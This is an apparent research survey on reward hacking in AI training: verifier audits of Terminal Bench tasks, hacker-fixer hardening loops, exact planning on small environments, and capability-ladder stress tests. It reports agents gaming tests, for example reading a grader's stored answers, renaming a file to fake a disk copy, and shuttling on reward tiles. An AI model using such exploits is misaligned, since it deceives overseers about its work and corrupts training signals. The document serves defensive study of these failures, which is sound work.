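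A larger audit covers command-line tasks from five collections. Three belong to the Terminal Bench family, benchmarks in which a script checks an agent's work in a terminal. The fourth is a related development set, and the fifth, SETA, contains automatically generated tasks. The auditors told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to find shortcuts past the verifier, without letting them read it. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a language-model judge classified 3,632 as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The auditors checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

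Many of these exploits are simple. One task asked for a script that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports their health. The agent noticed that the test files had names like "healthy" and "failing", and wrote a script that looked only at the names. In another task, an agent had to repair a program that copies disk images. It replaced the program with a command that gives the original file a second name, and this passed because the verifier compared only the contents.

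*Terminal Wrench* (2026), the dataset that came out of this audit, describes the exploits as specific to each task rather than to the harness, which makes them harder to patch. So whether one patch can protect many tasks depends on the benchmark. In a detection test included with the dataset, a language model's score ranked a hack above an honest attempt 97% of the time, and 92% when the researchers removed the attacker's reasoning from the transcript.

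The published counts of hackable environments differ. The Terminal Wrench paper, from April 2026, gives 331. By June the figure was 323 out of 1,968 tasks (16%), and in October Zeng and colleagues give 409 out of 1,860 (22%). All three report the same 3,632 hacks. The task totals differ because the higher one counts a task twice if it appears in two benchmarks. That doesn't explain the rise from 323 to 409, because counting each task once should lower the number of hackable environments or leave it unchanged.

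The increase comes entirely from benchmarks other than SETA, whose combined count rises from 85 to 171 while SETA's stays at 238. Terminal Bench 2.0 alone goes from 13 to 47 of its 89 tasks. Crediting shared tasks to a different benchmark could explain the Terminal Bench change, but not the doubling of the combined count. New attacks can't explain the doubling either if the set of hacks is the same. The auditors most likely revised how they matched hacks to environments. Until the counts are reconciled, it is safest to say that models told to cheat could hack between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks.

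The maintainers have since revised some of these tasks after community review. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) starts from a release with 28 of the 89 tasks revised and plants exploits in it so that researchers can count their use.

### The hacker-fixer loop

The hacker-fixer loop automates the repairs as well as the search for exploits. The first version, from June 2026, has three roles, all normally filled by language models. Zeng and colleagues use a later version. The hacker is told to pass a task's verifier without solving the task. When it succeeds, the fixer gets the tests and a summary of what the hacker did, and edits the tests or the environment to block the exploit. It may not edit the task's instructions. The solver then attempts the original task honestly under the patched verifier. If the solver succeeds, the patch stays and the hacker attacks the new version. If it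 fails, the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with the log of the solver's failure.

Before the first round, the solver gets up to four attempts at the unmodified task, and the loop excludes the task if they all fail. The loop declares a task robust if the hacker fails three times in one round, with summaries of its earlier failures to learn from, or if the fixer decides in three consecutive rounds that the supposed hack was an honest solution. Otherwise it stops after ten rounds. A task declared robust may still be vulnerable to a different hacker or to the same one with more attempts.

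For the first eight rounds, hackers can read the verifier's source code, which helps them find exploits that blind attackers seldom find. In one KernelBench example, attackers with access to the source twice found an exploit involving the verifier's timing, while none of 49 blind attempts found it. The developers recommend ending with blind rounds to check that the verifier also resists the attacker they consider realistic. In the prompt, they also instruct the hacker not to use an exploit that it would have had almost no chance of discovering without the source. This version of the loop therefore takes some account of reachability, although its purpose is to find the worst case.

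A fixer that finds a general defence can also add it to a shared pool, and fixers working on other tasks copy it into their own verifiers. This suits KernelBench because all 100 tasks in the experiment shared the same timing and correctness checks. In KernelBench, a model writes GPU code and is scored on how many times faster it runs than a reference program. The pool collected 171 changes from 45 tasks. On the task that the developers examined most closely, the final verifier contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none of its own.

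Gemini 3 Flash acted as both hacker and fixer throughout. To test its repairs against stronger models, the developers collected blind attacks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on KernelBench, also from Claude Opus 4.7. Some attackers received a description of a published exploit, and others received no hint. The table shows the attack success rate and the share of honest solutions that passed, before and after hardening. For KernelBench, the "after" figures are for a verifier that the developers had loosened again, for reasons explained below.

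| Benchmark and attacker | Attacks with a hint | Attacks without a hint | Honest solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% → 0% | 61% → 0% | 90% → 92% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench zeros are limited evidence because they come from a single task. None of Gemini's 49 unhinted attempts succeeded, but an exploit that worked 6% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of going unseen. The developers also collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. That is a fair test of attackers who never learn whether they passed, but a policy in training does learn this and can adapt.

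The Terminal Bench results cover 77 tasks and are more representative of messy verifiers. Even after hardening, one blind attempt in six succeeded, including a few honest solutions by agents that ignored the instruction to cheat. When a judge filtered these out, hardening reduced the success rate from 32% to 13%. Hints made a large difference. Most of the eight published exploits tamper with programs that the verifier relies on, such as the shell or the test runner, and the loop blocked them only partly. The June version ran the verifier in the same container as the agent, so an agent could leave a modified program for the verifier to run.

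The developers turned off features of the loop to see which ones mattered. On KernelBench, a blind hacker without the pool stopped finding exploits after two rounds, and the resulting verifier still let through 52% of Gemini's hinted attacks. Adding only the pool cut this to 6%, and adding only source access cut it to 2%. On Terminal Bench, where tasks share less, source access made hinted attacks succeed less often. With the pool but without source access, they succeeded slightly more often than before hardening. The developers suspect that the blind hacker never tried such exploits, and that the repairs it prompted added shell code the exploits could use.

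### Repairs that reject honest solutions

The main drawback of hardening is that a repair can reject honest solutions along with the exploit. On KernelBench, this went unnoticed because the loop checked patches against the benchmark's fixed reference solution instead of a language-model solver. The reference solution never uses the standard function through which models submit their graphics code, so it still passed when fixers blocked that function to stop an exploit. After eight rounds, the verifier rejected every honest solution from both test models. Its attack success rate was 0%, as it would be for any verifier that rejects everything.

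The developers then showed the fixer one honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This raised the honest pass rates to those in the table without letting any of the attacks back in. On the verifier from round five, however, the same change raised the success rate of hinted attacks by Gemini from 5% to 41%. Much of the verifier's protection at that stage had come from its excessive strictness.

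Terminal Bench had a language-model solver from the start, but honest solutions still passed 11 percentage points less often after hardening. A solver's success shows that one honest approach still passes, but others may now fail. One task asked agents to debug a logistic regression. Some hackers had faked the signal that the model had finished fitting, so the fixer added a test comparing the model's gradients with those of a reference. The test stopped the fakes but also failed honest agents who had added regularization, a common technique that changes the gradients.

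Rajan ran into the same problem when a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits on 11 flawed tasks. A language-model judge, which read the tests without running them, approved the repairs on 10 of the 11. When Rajan ran a sample of eight approved tests, six failed on the project's own correct solution and only one worked as intended. One of the faulty tests expected decoded output from a function that encodes special characters. Rajan added a check that runs every new test against the correct solution first, and it rejected 65 of 105 tests (62%). With repeated attempts, 9 of the 11 tasks received tests that passed both this check and the judge's review. The judge still relied on reading a test to decide whether it would catch the exploit, and a test that accepts the project's solution may reject a different correct one.

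Rejecting honest work matters more in training than in a benchmark, because an exploit gets a bigger push when fewer honest solutions pass. The batch of sixteen attempts at the grid problem contained eight honest solutions and one exploit. If a repair misses the exploit and rejects four of the honest solutions, the exploit's push rises from +0.9 to +1.5, and each rejected honest solution gets −0.7. Prime Intellect's rule against the letter "v" backfired in much the same way.

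How large a loss of honest solutions is acceptable depends on which exploits count. On Terminal Bench, the pool with a blind hacker reduced unhinted attacks by 20 points and honest solutions by 2. Giving the hacker source access reduced unhinted attacks by another 5 points and honest solutions by another 12. That further loss is probably not justified if the only concern is exploits that a policy would find unaided, but there is a reason to accept it if the verifier should also withstand the published exploits, because source access was what reduced those.

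Better validation makes the choice less stark. The version that Zeng and colleagues tested in October also reruns known honest solutions against every patch. Claude Opus 5 solved 91% of attempts honestly with all the validation steps, compared with 71% without them.

Some tasks have flaws that no change to the verifier can fix. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks identical to an ordinary deletion, so any verifier that only inspects the final state must accept both or reject both. The developers would have to redesign how the task runs or remove the task from the training set.

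## The case for solving small environments completely

If an attacker, such as the hacker in the hacker-fixer loop, finds no exploit, it may have stopped searching too soon. A designer can rule this out by testing the reward in an environment small enough to solve completely. An exact planner can then compute the highest proxy reward that any behaviour can earn, along with a behaviour that earns it. If honest behaviour earns just as much, this proves that no exploit in that environment can earn more.

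The planner needs the world as a Markov decision process, which is a list of states, the actions available in each, the chance of each next state, and the reward. If the task has a fixed number of steps, backward induction solves it from the end. Let V_k(s) be the most reward an agent can still earn from state s with k steps left. With no steps left it is zero. After that,

V_k(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + V_{k−1}(s′) ],

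where s′ is the next state. If the next state is random, the planner averages over the possibilities.

Value iteration handles tasks without a fixed end. It repeats the same update, but multiplies the value of the next state by a discount γ slightly below 1, and stops when the values barely change. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) calls the resulting policy ε-optimal, meaning that it earns within ε of the best possible reward from every state.

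### A corridor with a badly placed bonus

In one example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 6. It has 12 steps and moves one cell left or right at each step. Reaching cell 6 gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The designers want the agent to go there directly, and to encourage this they give a reward of 1 for every entry into cell 2.

With one step left, cell 5 is worth 5 because the goal is next to it, cells 1 and 3 are worth 1, and the others are worth 0. With four steps left, cell 2 is worth 5 because the agent has just enough time to reach the goal. With six steps left, cell 2 is worth 6 because the agent can step out and back in for one more point before leaving for the goal. Every two further steps add another point. The start is two steps from cell 2 and the first entry earns 1 point, so the start is worth 9.

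| Behaviour | Reward with 12 steps | Reward with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 6 | 6 |
| Shuttle in and out of cell 2 until time runs out | 6 | 10 |
| Shuttle, then finish | 9 | 13 |

The best exploit also completes the task, reaching cell 6 on the last permitted step, so a designer who checks only whether the agent finished will miss it. With 12 steps, 65 routes earn more than the straight walk, and all of them end at the goal. A designer would have to look at the number of steps or the visits to cell 2 to notice the problem.

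The exploit's reward also grows with the horizon. When the number of steps H is even and at least six, the best reward is H/2 + 3. With six steps, the best reward is 6 and only the straight walk earns it, so a designer who shortened the episodes to save compute would think the reward function was sound. With 100 steps, the best exploit earns 53, while the straight walk still earns 6.

The planner's work grows slowly by comparison. It evaluates 11 possible moves per step, or 132 for the 12-step task and 220 for the 20-step task. An agent moving at random would follow one of the best routes about once in 256 episodes of the short task and about once in 4,096 of the long one.

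The planner has to use the target run's settings. If the corridor has no step limit and the discount is 0.99, shuttling forever is worth about 50 from cell 2, while heading for the goal is worth about 4.9, so the best policy never finishes. If the discount is between roughly 0.53 and 0.85, walking straight to the goal is best and the exploit disappears.

The planner must also give the agent the information the real policy will have. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that with a fixed number of steps, the best policy may have to change its action as time runs out. In the corridor, a policy that always makes the same move in the same cell can earn at most 6, since it either walks past cell 2 or shuttles forever. A planner restricted to such policies would miss the exploit. This restriction would be a mistake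 for a language-model agent, which can usually read its own history and count its steps.

Suppose the designers reward the agent for entering cell 2 only the first time. The planner finds that no route earns more than 6, whatever the step limit, and that 91 routes earn exactly 6 within 12 steps. Only one of these is the straight walk. The agent no longer gains by delaying, but it still has no incentive to take the shortest route. A small penalty for each step would add one.

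### From one optimum to every exploit

A planner normally returns one best policy, but designers want to know about all the exploits, because a fix that blocks the highest-scoring exploit may still allow the next one.

One approach is to list the near-optimal policies. For each state and number of steps left, the planner computes how much reward each action loses relative to the best one. If the environment is deterministic, the losses along a route add up to the gap between its reward and the maximum, so a program can follow every branch whose total loss stays within a chosen tolerance. In the 12-step corridor, a tolerance of 0 gives eight routes, which differ only in whether each return trip to cell 2 goes through cell 1 or cell 3. A tolerance of 1 gives 32 routes, and a tolerance of 2 gives all 65 that beat the straight walk.

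A list like this soon becomes long and repetitive. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) describes a more compact alternative, finding the largest set of actions in each state such that the agent stays within ε of the optimum whichever of them it picks. Finding these sets is harder than planning, and a general-purpose solver may need time exponential in the number of state-action pairs.

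The other approach represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Only some points are achievable, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that these constraints are linear, so the achievable points form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each vertex (corner) comes from a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Finding the best policy then means finding the vertex furthest in the direction of the reward, which is a linear programming problem.

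This also gives a way to rank the exploits. The second-best vertex is a neighbour of the best one, and the third-best is a neighbour of one of those two, so a program can start at the optimum and work downwards without visiting every vertex. Unlike the list of routes, the ranking works when the environment is random. Changing the reward does not move the vertices, so after a repair only their order needs recomputing. The drawback is the number of vertices, since twenty states with four actions each allow about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies.

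Neither list shows which high-scoring policies are exploits and which are good solutions. To tell them apart, the designers also need the true reward. They can often write it down for a small world because they can see the world's whole state, even when they couldn't write it down for the real task.

### When a proxy can be hacked at all

With both rewards in hand, a designer can ask whether they ever disagree about which of two policies is better. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

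J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. In the corridor, let J₁ be the proxy and let J₂ fall with every step the agent takes to reach the goal. Shuttling and then finishing raises J₁ from 6 to 9 but takes 12 steps instead of 6, so the pair is hackable.

Their theorem that only an identical ranking or a constant reward rules out hacking doesn't need the set of all policies. It holds for any set that contains an open set, meaning that from some policy in the set one can move a little in every direction without leaving it. The polytope shows why. Each reward is an arrow pointing in the direction that raises it fastest. Two arrows that point in different directions can be drawn with equal length from the same point. Moving in the direction from the first arrow's tip to the second's then raises the second reward and lowers the first. An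 open set has room for a small move in that direction, so hacking is possible.

The set of policies within any ε > 0 of the best proxy reward contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that act almost deterministically. The theorem therefore still applies if a designer considers only good policies.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is a second reward that forms an unhackable pair with the first and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set, so a computer can check every pair of policies.

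Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It has eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms, so there are 28 pairs to compare. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together but earns half as much proxy reward. Designers would find this threshold hard to guess, but comparing every pair of policies reveals it. Skalse and colleagues also released software that lists every ordering of a given set of policies that some reward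 function can produce.

The definition is very strict, as they admit. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn little proxy reward and a lot of true reward. That counts as a disagreement between the two rewards, although no optimizer would find this behavior while learning to wash dishes. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to a set of two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a trusted reference policy. This is closer to the purpose of a stress test, which is to find out whether moving from the reference to the proxy's optimum lowers the true reward. It doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training passes through.

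### When more optimization starts to hurt

Karwowski and colleagues study that path. They ask when the true reward, having first risen along with the proxy, begins to fall.

The proxy and the true reward can be drawn as two arrows with an angle θ between them. If training starts from a policy well inside the polytope, such as one that acts at random, it moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This also raises the true reward as long as θ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope, where some action's frequency has dropped to zero and can't go lower. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

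Suppose the face's outward direction is 30 degrees from the proxy. Sliding along the face then raises the proxy half as fast as before. In two dimensions, sliding lowers the true reward if it lies 45 degrees from the proxy on the same side as the outward direction, but raises it if it lies only 20 degrees away. In general, the true reward can start to fall only when its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the face's outward direction. The angle between the proxy and the outward direction never grows during training, so further optimization makes a fall more likely.

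Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. Let η be a policy's list of frequencies and R₁ the proxy, projected onto the space that the polytope occupies. If θ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in η) < sin(θ) · ‖R₁‖.

In the example, the gain per unit of distance has dropped to 0.5 of its original value. Training stops at the face when θ is 45 degrees, because the threshold is 0.71, but continues when θ is 20 degrees, because the threshold is then 0.34.

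"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests its theory in grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, random worlds of up to 512 states, and two other kinds of environment. Each environment was given a random true reward and a second random reward, which were blended to make ten proxies at different distances from the true one. Value iteration then optimized each proxy, with a bonus for acting randomly that was gradually reduced, taking the policy from random behaviour to the proxy's exact optimum. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The rate may differ for rewards that people design, since designers choose them with care but may also make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

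The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. It also needs a bound on θ, and if the true angle is larger than that bound, the policy may lose as much as it would with no rule. For a designer running a stress test, the geometry is probably more useful as an explanation than as a stopping rule. In a pilot run that ends while the policy is still inside the polytope, both rewards will rise together, even when the optimum is bad.

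### The gridworld studies

Researchers have for years used small environments to study flawed rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set built at DeepMind, each on a grid no larger than 10 by 10. In each environment, the agent learns from a visible reward, and a performance function hidden from the agent measures what the designers want.

In Boat Race, the agent should sail clockwise round a track. It earns 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses 1 on every step. Stepping on and off the same arrow tile earns 3 and loses 2 every two steps, which nets 50 over a 100-step episode, the same as sailing laps. A planner that returns only one optimal policy might return the laps, and the designer would miss the flaw in the reward. The designer therefore has to compute every optimal policy here.

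In another world, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses these worlds, this route earns a visible reward of 45 and a true reward of 35, while a detour that avoids this earns 43 on both. A two-point difference would be easy to miss in a noisy reward curve, but an exact planner will always choose the route with the higher visible reward.

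Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In Boat Race, the box world and two others, both earned high visible reward but scored poorly on the hidden measure. Getting them to maximize even the visible reward took "quite a bit of hyperparameter tuning", though a planner can solve these worlds without any.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the worlds to text for language models. The prompt contained the grid as characters, the agent's symbol and the four moves, but nothing about the goal or the reward. They shortened the episodes to 50 steps. They tested four large models over 100 episodes each without training them further, then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO on four of the worlds. The table gives their Boat Race results. The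 bottom row follows from the rules.

| Agent in Boat Race, 50 steps | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, untrained on the task | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained on the task | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, untrained on the task | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained on the task | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after training | about 22 | about 0 |
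| Honest laps | about 25 | about 50 |

GPT-5-mini often fell into a two-cell loop, and its reasoning mentioned going back and forth. But it was never shown the reward, so the loop is weak evidence of reward hacking. The trained models are better evidence. Before training, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models scored between −23 and −36 on both measures. Training led them to step back and forth on one arrow tile, which raised the visible reward almost to its maximum, but they made hardly any progress round the track.

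Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. The model finds the loop at once and never samples a full lap, which they describe as the globally optimal policy. But a lap is better than the loop only under the hidden measure. Their table lists a maximum visible reward of about 50 for Boat Race, which applies to the original 100-step episodes. With 50 steps the maximum is about 25, and the loop and the laps both earn it. Exact planning would have shown, before the first training run, that better exploration could not make the reward favour laps.

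The researchers tried several remedies, mostly in another environment, Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The agent loses 30 points for crossing it if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The hidden measure subtracts the 30 points every time. The safe route earns 41 points on both measures, and the shortcut earns more on the visible reward when the supervisor is absent. The best policy under the visible reward is therefore to take the safe route when the supervisor is present and the shortcut otherwise. Its average score is 15 points lower on the hidden measure than on the visible reward, because it crosses the tile without a visible penalty in half of its episodes.

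The trained models show nearly that gap. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden in two of its three runs, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25 in runs that stopped before fully converging. An agent that always took the shortcut could average at most 34 visible, so the larger model must usually have avoided the tile when the supervisor was there. It had come close to the planner's optimum, which in this world is the exploit.

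Comparing actions step by step, instead of scoring whole episodes, didn't change the outcome. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit without preventing it, and a longer record of past moves made no difference. A small bonus for randomness didn't help in any of the worlds, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent. In these two worlds the trained models ended up close to what a planner would have predicted, which is the best evidence that exact solutions can show what a language model will learn.

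### Where the proof stops

The most obvious limit is size. Value iteration can handle many states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts each state must record. Giving the corridor's bonus only once already doubles the states, because each must record whether the agent has collected it. Ten plants that can each be wet or dry multiply the states by 1,024. For a language model writing text, the state is everything written so far, and for a coding agent it also includes the contents of the disk. Even with a few hundred states, Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate their stopping rule because the polytope has too many vertices.

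Designers can't solve the real task exactly, so they have to build a simplified version. For a coding agent, the states might record only whether it has edited the file, run the tests and submitted an answer. Solving this version can still reveal mistakes in how the reward's parts combine, such as a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly, or a per-step penalty so large that giving up scores higher than trying. Designers can also check these combinations at the full episode length, which is often impractical in a pilot run.

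A simplified version of an environment leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward signal from reward hacking that exploits bugs or gaps in the environment, and notes that the two overlap. An exact planner is good at exploiting flawed signals, but it can find a bug only if the bug is in its table of states and transitions. One Terminal Bench agent passed a disk-copying task by giving the original file a second name. A model of the task whose only actions were "copy correctly" and "copy incorrectly" could not have produced that exploit. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator, which a simplified model of the robot would not have predicted either.

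Designers can narrow this gap by filling in the table with the results of running the real environment's code from every state, instead of writing the rules by hand. Then any bug that the listed actions can trigger will appear in the plan. This works for a gridworld, a small program that a computer can reset to any state. It doesn't work for an agent with a shell, because nobody can list everything the agent might type.

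An exact optimum may also be one that no learner reaches. Suppose a corridor gave a large bonus for one particular sequence of 40 left and right moves. The planner would rank that sequence first, but a policy that moved at random would produce it about once in a trillion attempts. Because the planner ranks exploits by reward and not by how easily a policy could reach them, a designer who fixed them in order might put the most effort into those that matter least.

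A learner can also settle on bad behaviour that isn't optimal. In Island Navigation, another of the worlds that Çağatan and Zhao used, the visible reward and the hidden measure are identical, and the best policy walks safely to the goal for about 45 points. The smaller models and the 7-billion model walked into the water instead. Falling in ends the episode, so the agent loses fewer points to step penalties than it would by wandering, and GRPO favoured the early end because the other attempts in the group were worse. One run of the 14-billion model reached the goal and scored close to the maximum, but its other runs did not do so consistently. A planner would have correctly found nothing wrong with this reward, but it would not have predicted the behaviour that training produced.

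## The case for making the trained policy itself more capable

An exact planner would not have exposed any flaw in Island Navigation's reward, yet training on that reward produced policies that walked into the water. Designers can find out what training will produce by running it. On this view, the best way to predict what a strong policy will do with a reward is to train another strong policy on the same reward. The usual pilot run predicts this badly because its policy is weak, so designers should deliberately make the policy more capable, in a setting where the compute needed is manageable.

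A policy in training looks for exploits the way the target run will, from its own outputs and with only the score to guide it. This leaves less doubt than a separate attacker would about whether a fluent policy would write the exploits found. Training against a grader can also reveal problems that a fixed test set misses. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language-model judges to pick the better of two short stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained on judges that answered immediately reached higher quality. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a larger learned judge measured quality. Still, choosing a grader by its test accuracy would usually have meant choosing the worse one to train on.

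### Nine flawed rewards in four environments

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* is the founding study for this view. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments, trained agents of varying capability on them, and compared the proxy reward with the true reward.

| Environment | What the designers want | Flawed proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, with some cars under the agent's control | Short commutes without harsh acceleration | Penalizes acceleration too little; penalizes lane changes too little; rewards average speed instead of short commutes; monitors speed only near the merge |
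| A pandemic, in which the agent sets the level of restrictions | A balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalizes illness too little; ignores political cost |
| Riverraid, an Atari flying game | Points, with smooth movement | Penalizes jerky movement too little; adds a penalty for shooting |
| Insulin dosing for a simulated diabetic patient | Good care at a reasonable cost | Treats health risk and the cost of treatment as interchangeable |

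The flaws fall into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right goals but gives one of them the wrong weight, as when the traffic proxy barely penalizes lane changes. A proxy with an ontological error measures the wrong quantity for the right idea, such as speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error covers too little of the world, such as only the stretch of road near the merge.

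With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents got less true reward than weaker ones. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a capability threshold where the agent's behaviour changed in kind, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The other four proxies were also flawed, but more capable agents did not get less true reward with them.

The average-speed proxy, under which only the larger networks kept their car off the highway, shows how a sudden loss can happen. In an invented example, 40 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, all 41 cars travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds each. If it waits, the other 40 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds each, while the waiting car spends the whole 600-second episode off the highway. Waiting raises the average speed from 20 to 24.4 metres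 per second, but it also raises the average commute from 50 to 53.7 seconds.

Average speed and average commute diverge because a stopped car lowers the average speed by a fixed amount, while its commute grows for as long as it waits. If the episode lasted 1,200 seconds, the average speed would still be 24.4 but the average commute would be 68.3 seconds.

Merging more smoothly improves both the proxy and the true reward, so the two rise together as long as larger networks only get better at merging. Holding the car back is a different strategy, and results from networks that all merge don't reveal it. A designer who extrapolated from those results would predict further improvement. Pan and colleagues therefore warn that such phase transitions make it hard to monitor the safety of AI systems.

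### Four ways to raise capability

Pan and colleagues varied four quantities, which are worth keeping apart because each can bring out different exploits.

One way to make the policy more capable is to increase its model capacity, the number of parameters in its network. A larger network can represent strategies that depend on more details of the situation. In the pandemic environment, under the proxy that ignored political cost, a larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than a smaller one. This earned a high proxy reward because it kept the number of intensive-care patients low and avoided the economic damage of a long lockdown. But the public would have faced restrictions when hardly anyone seemed ill, and the proxy left out the political cost of this.

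Longer training gives the policy more chances to find an exploit and more updates to reinforce it. In Riverraid, when the proxy penalized jerky movement too little, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training lowered the true reward.

Action resolution is how finely the agent can control its actions. In the traffic environment, Pan and colleagues varied it by rounding the policy's chosen action to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, with smaller steps giving finer control. As control became finer, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. An exploit in moving traffic is likely to depend on timing, and a car that can only brake hard or not at all can't hold the gap or speed the exploit requires.

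Observation fidelity is how accurately the agent sees its environment. When the researchers randomly tested a larger share of the population in the pandemic environment, the true reward fell slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy. Better testing reveals infections before they fill hospitals, and the agent needs that information to impose restrictions before illness is visible.

These last two results matter for anyone who watches only the reward curve, because the curve barely moved while the policy got worse.

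A language-model agent gets the equivalent of finer actions from more tools, more write access or longer outputs, and the equivalent of cleaner observations from access to test logs and file listings. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte service log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the task's directory, found a file where the grader stored the precomputed identifiers, and copied them in two calls. When Thaman made the file's folder inaccessible, o3 solved the task honestly. A trial with an agent that could not list files would have missed this exploit, however large the agent's model was.

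### Building a ladder of policies

The study suggests a procedure that a designer can follow before a target run. The designer fixes the reward, the prompts and the training recipe, then trains a series of policies, each more capable than the last. Ideally only one of the four quantities changes from one policy to the next. The designer measures each policy's proxy reward and true reward on the same held-out prompts. Measuring the true reward may take human checkers or a slow, strict verifier, but a few hundred outputs per policy are enough because no policy is trained on the true reward.

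A small environment takes less compute per step, so the designer can extend the ladder beyond the target run in some respects, such as by training for many more steps, drawing more samples per prompt, or showing the policy more of the grader's feedback than the target policy will receive.

Suppose a ladder of four model sizes gives these invented results, as pass rates under the grader and under a trusted check.

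| Rung | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest policy | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Largest policy | 0.81 | 0.44 |

The largest policy has the best proxy reward and a lower true reward than the third. Before calling this a warning, the designer has to rule out noise. Let T be the true reward at a rung and s its standard error. A reasonable rule is to raise a warning at rung j if its proxy reward is at least as high as at some lower rung i, and

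T_i − T_j > 2·√(s_i² + s_j²).

With 400 checked outputs per rung, each standard error is about 0.025, so the threshold is 0.07 and the drop of 0.13 counts as a warning. With 50 outputs, the threshold would be 0.20 and the drop would not count as one. Training runs also vary, as they did in Island Navigation, so several runs per rung are safer than many outputs from one run.

The rule doesn't require the proxy reward to rise, because in two of Pan and colleagues' experiments the proxy stayed flat while the true reward fell. If both rewards fall, training more likely failed, which a designer would want to fix anyway. There is a weaker warning at the third rung, where the proxy reward rose by 0.13 and the true reward by only 0.07. Nearly half of the apparent gain was therefore false, even though the policy was still improving.

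The designer should apply the same rule to checkpoints within each run, because true reward may peak before the final checkpoint. The designer can plot the results against KL divergence from the starting policy as well as step count. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true reward at almost the same KL, which would let a designer use a small policy's stopping point for a larger one. They saw similar results with a second reward-model size but tried only two policy sizes.

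If even a few hundred true rewards are too many to collect, anomaly detection is a less demanding option. Pan and colleagues proposed using a detector that compares an unknown policy with a trusted one and flags aberrant behaviour.

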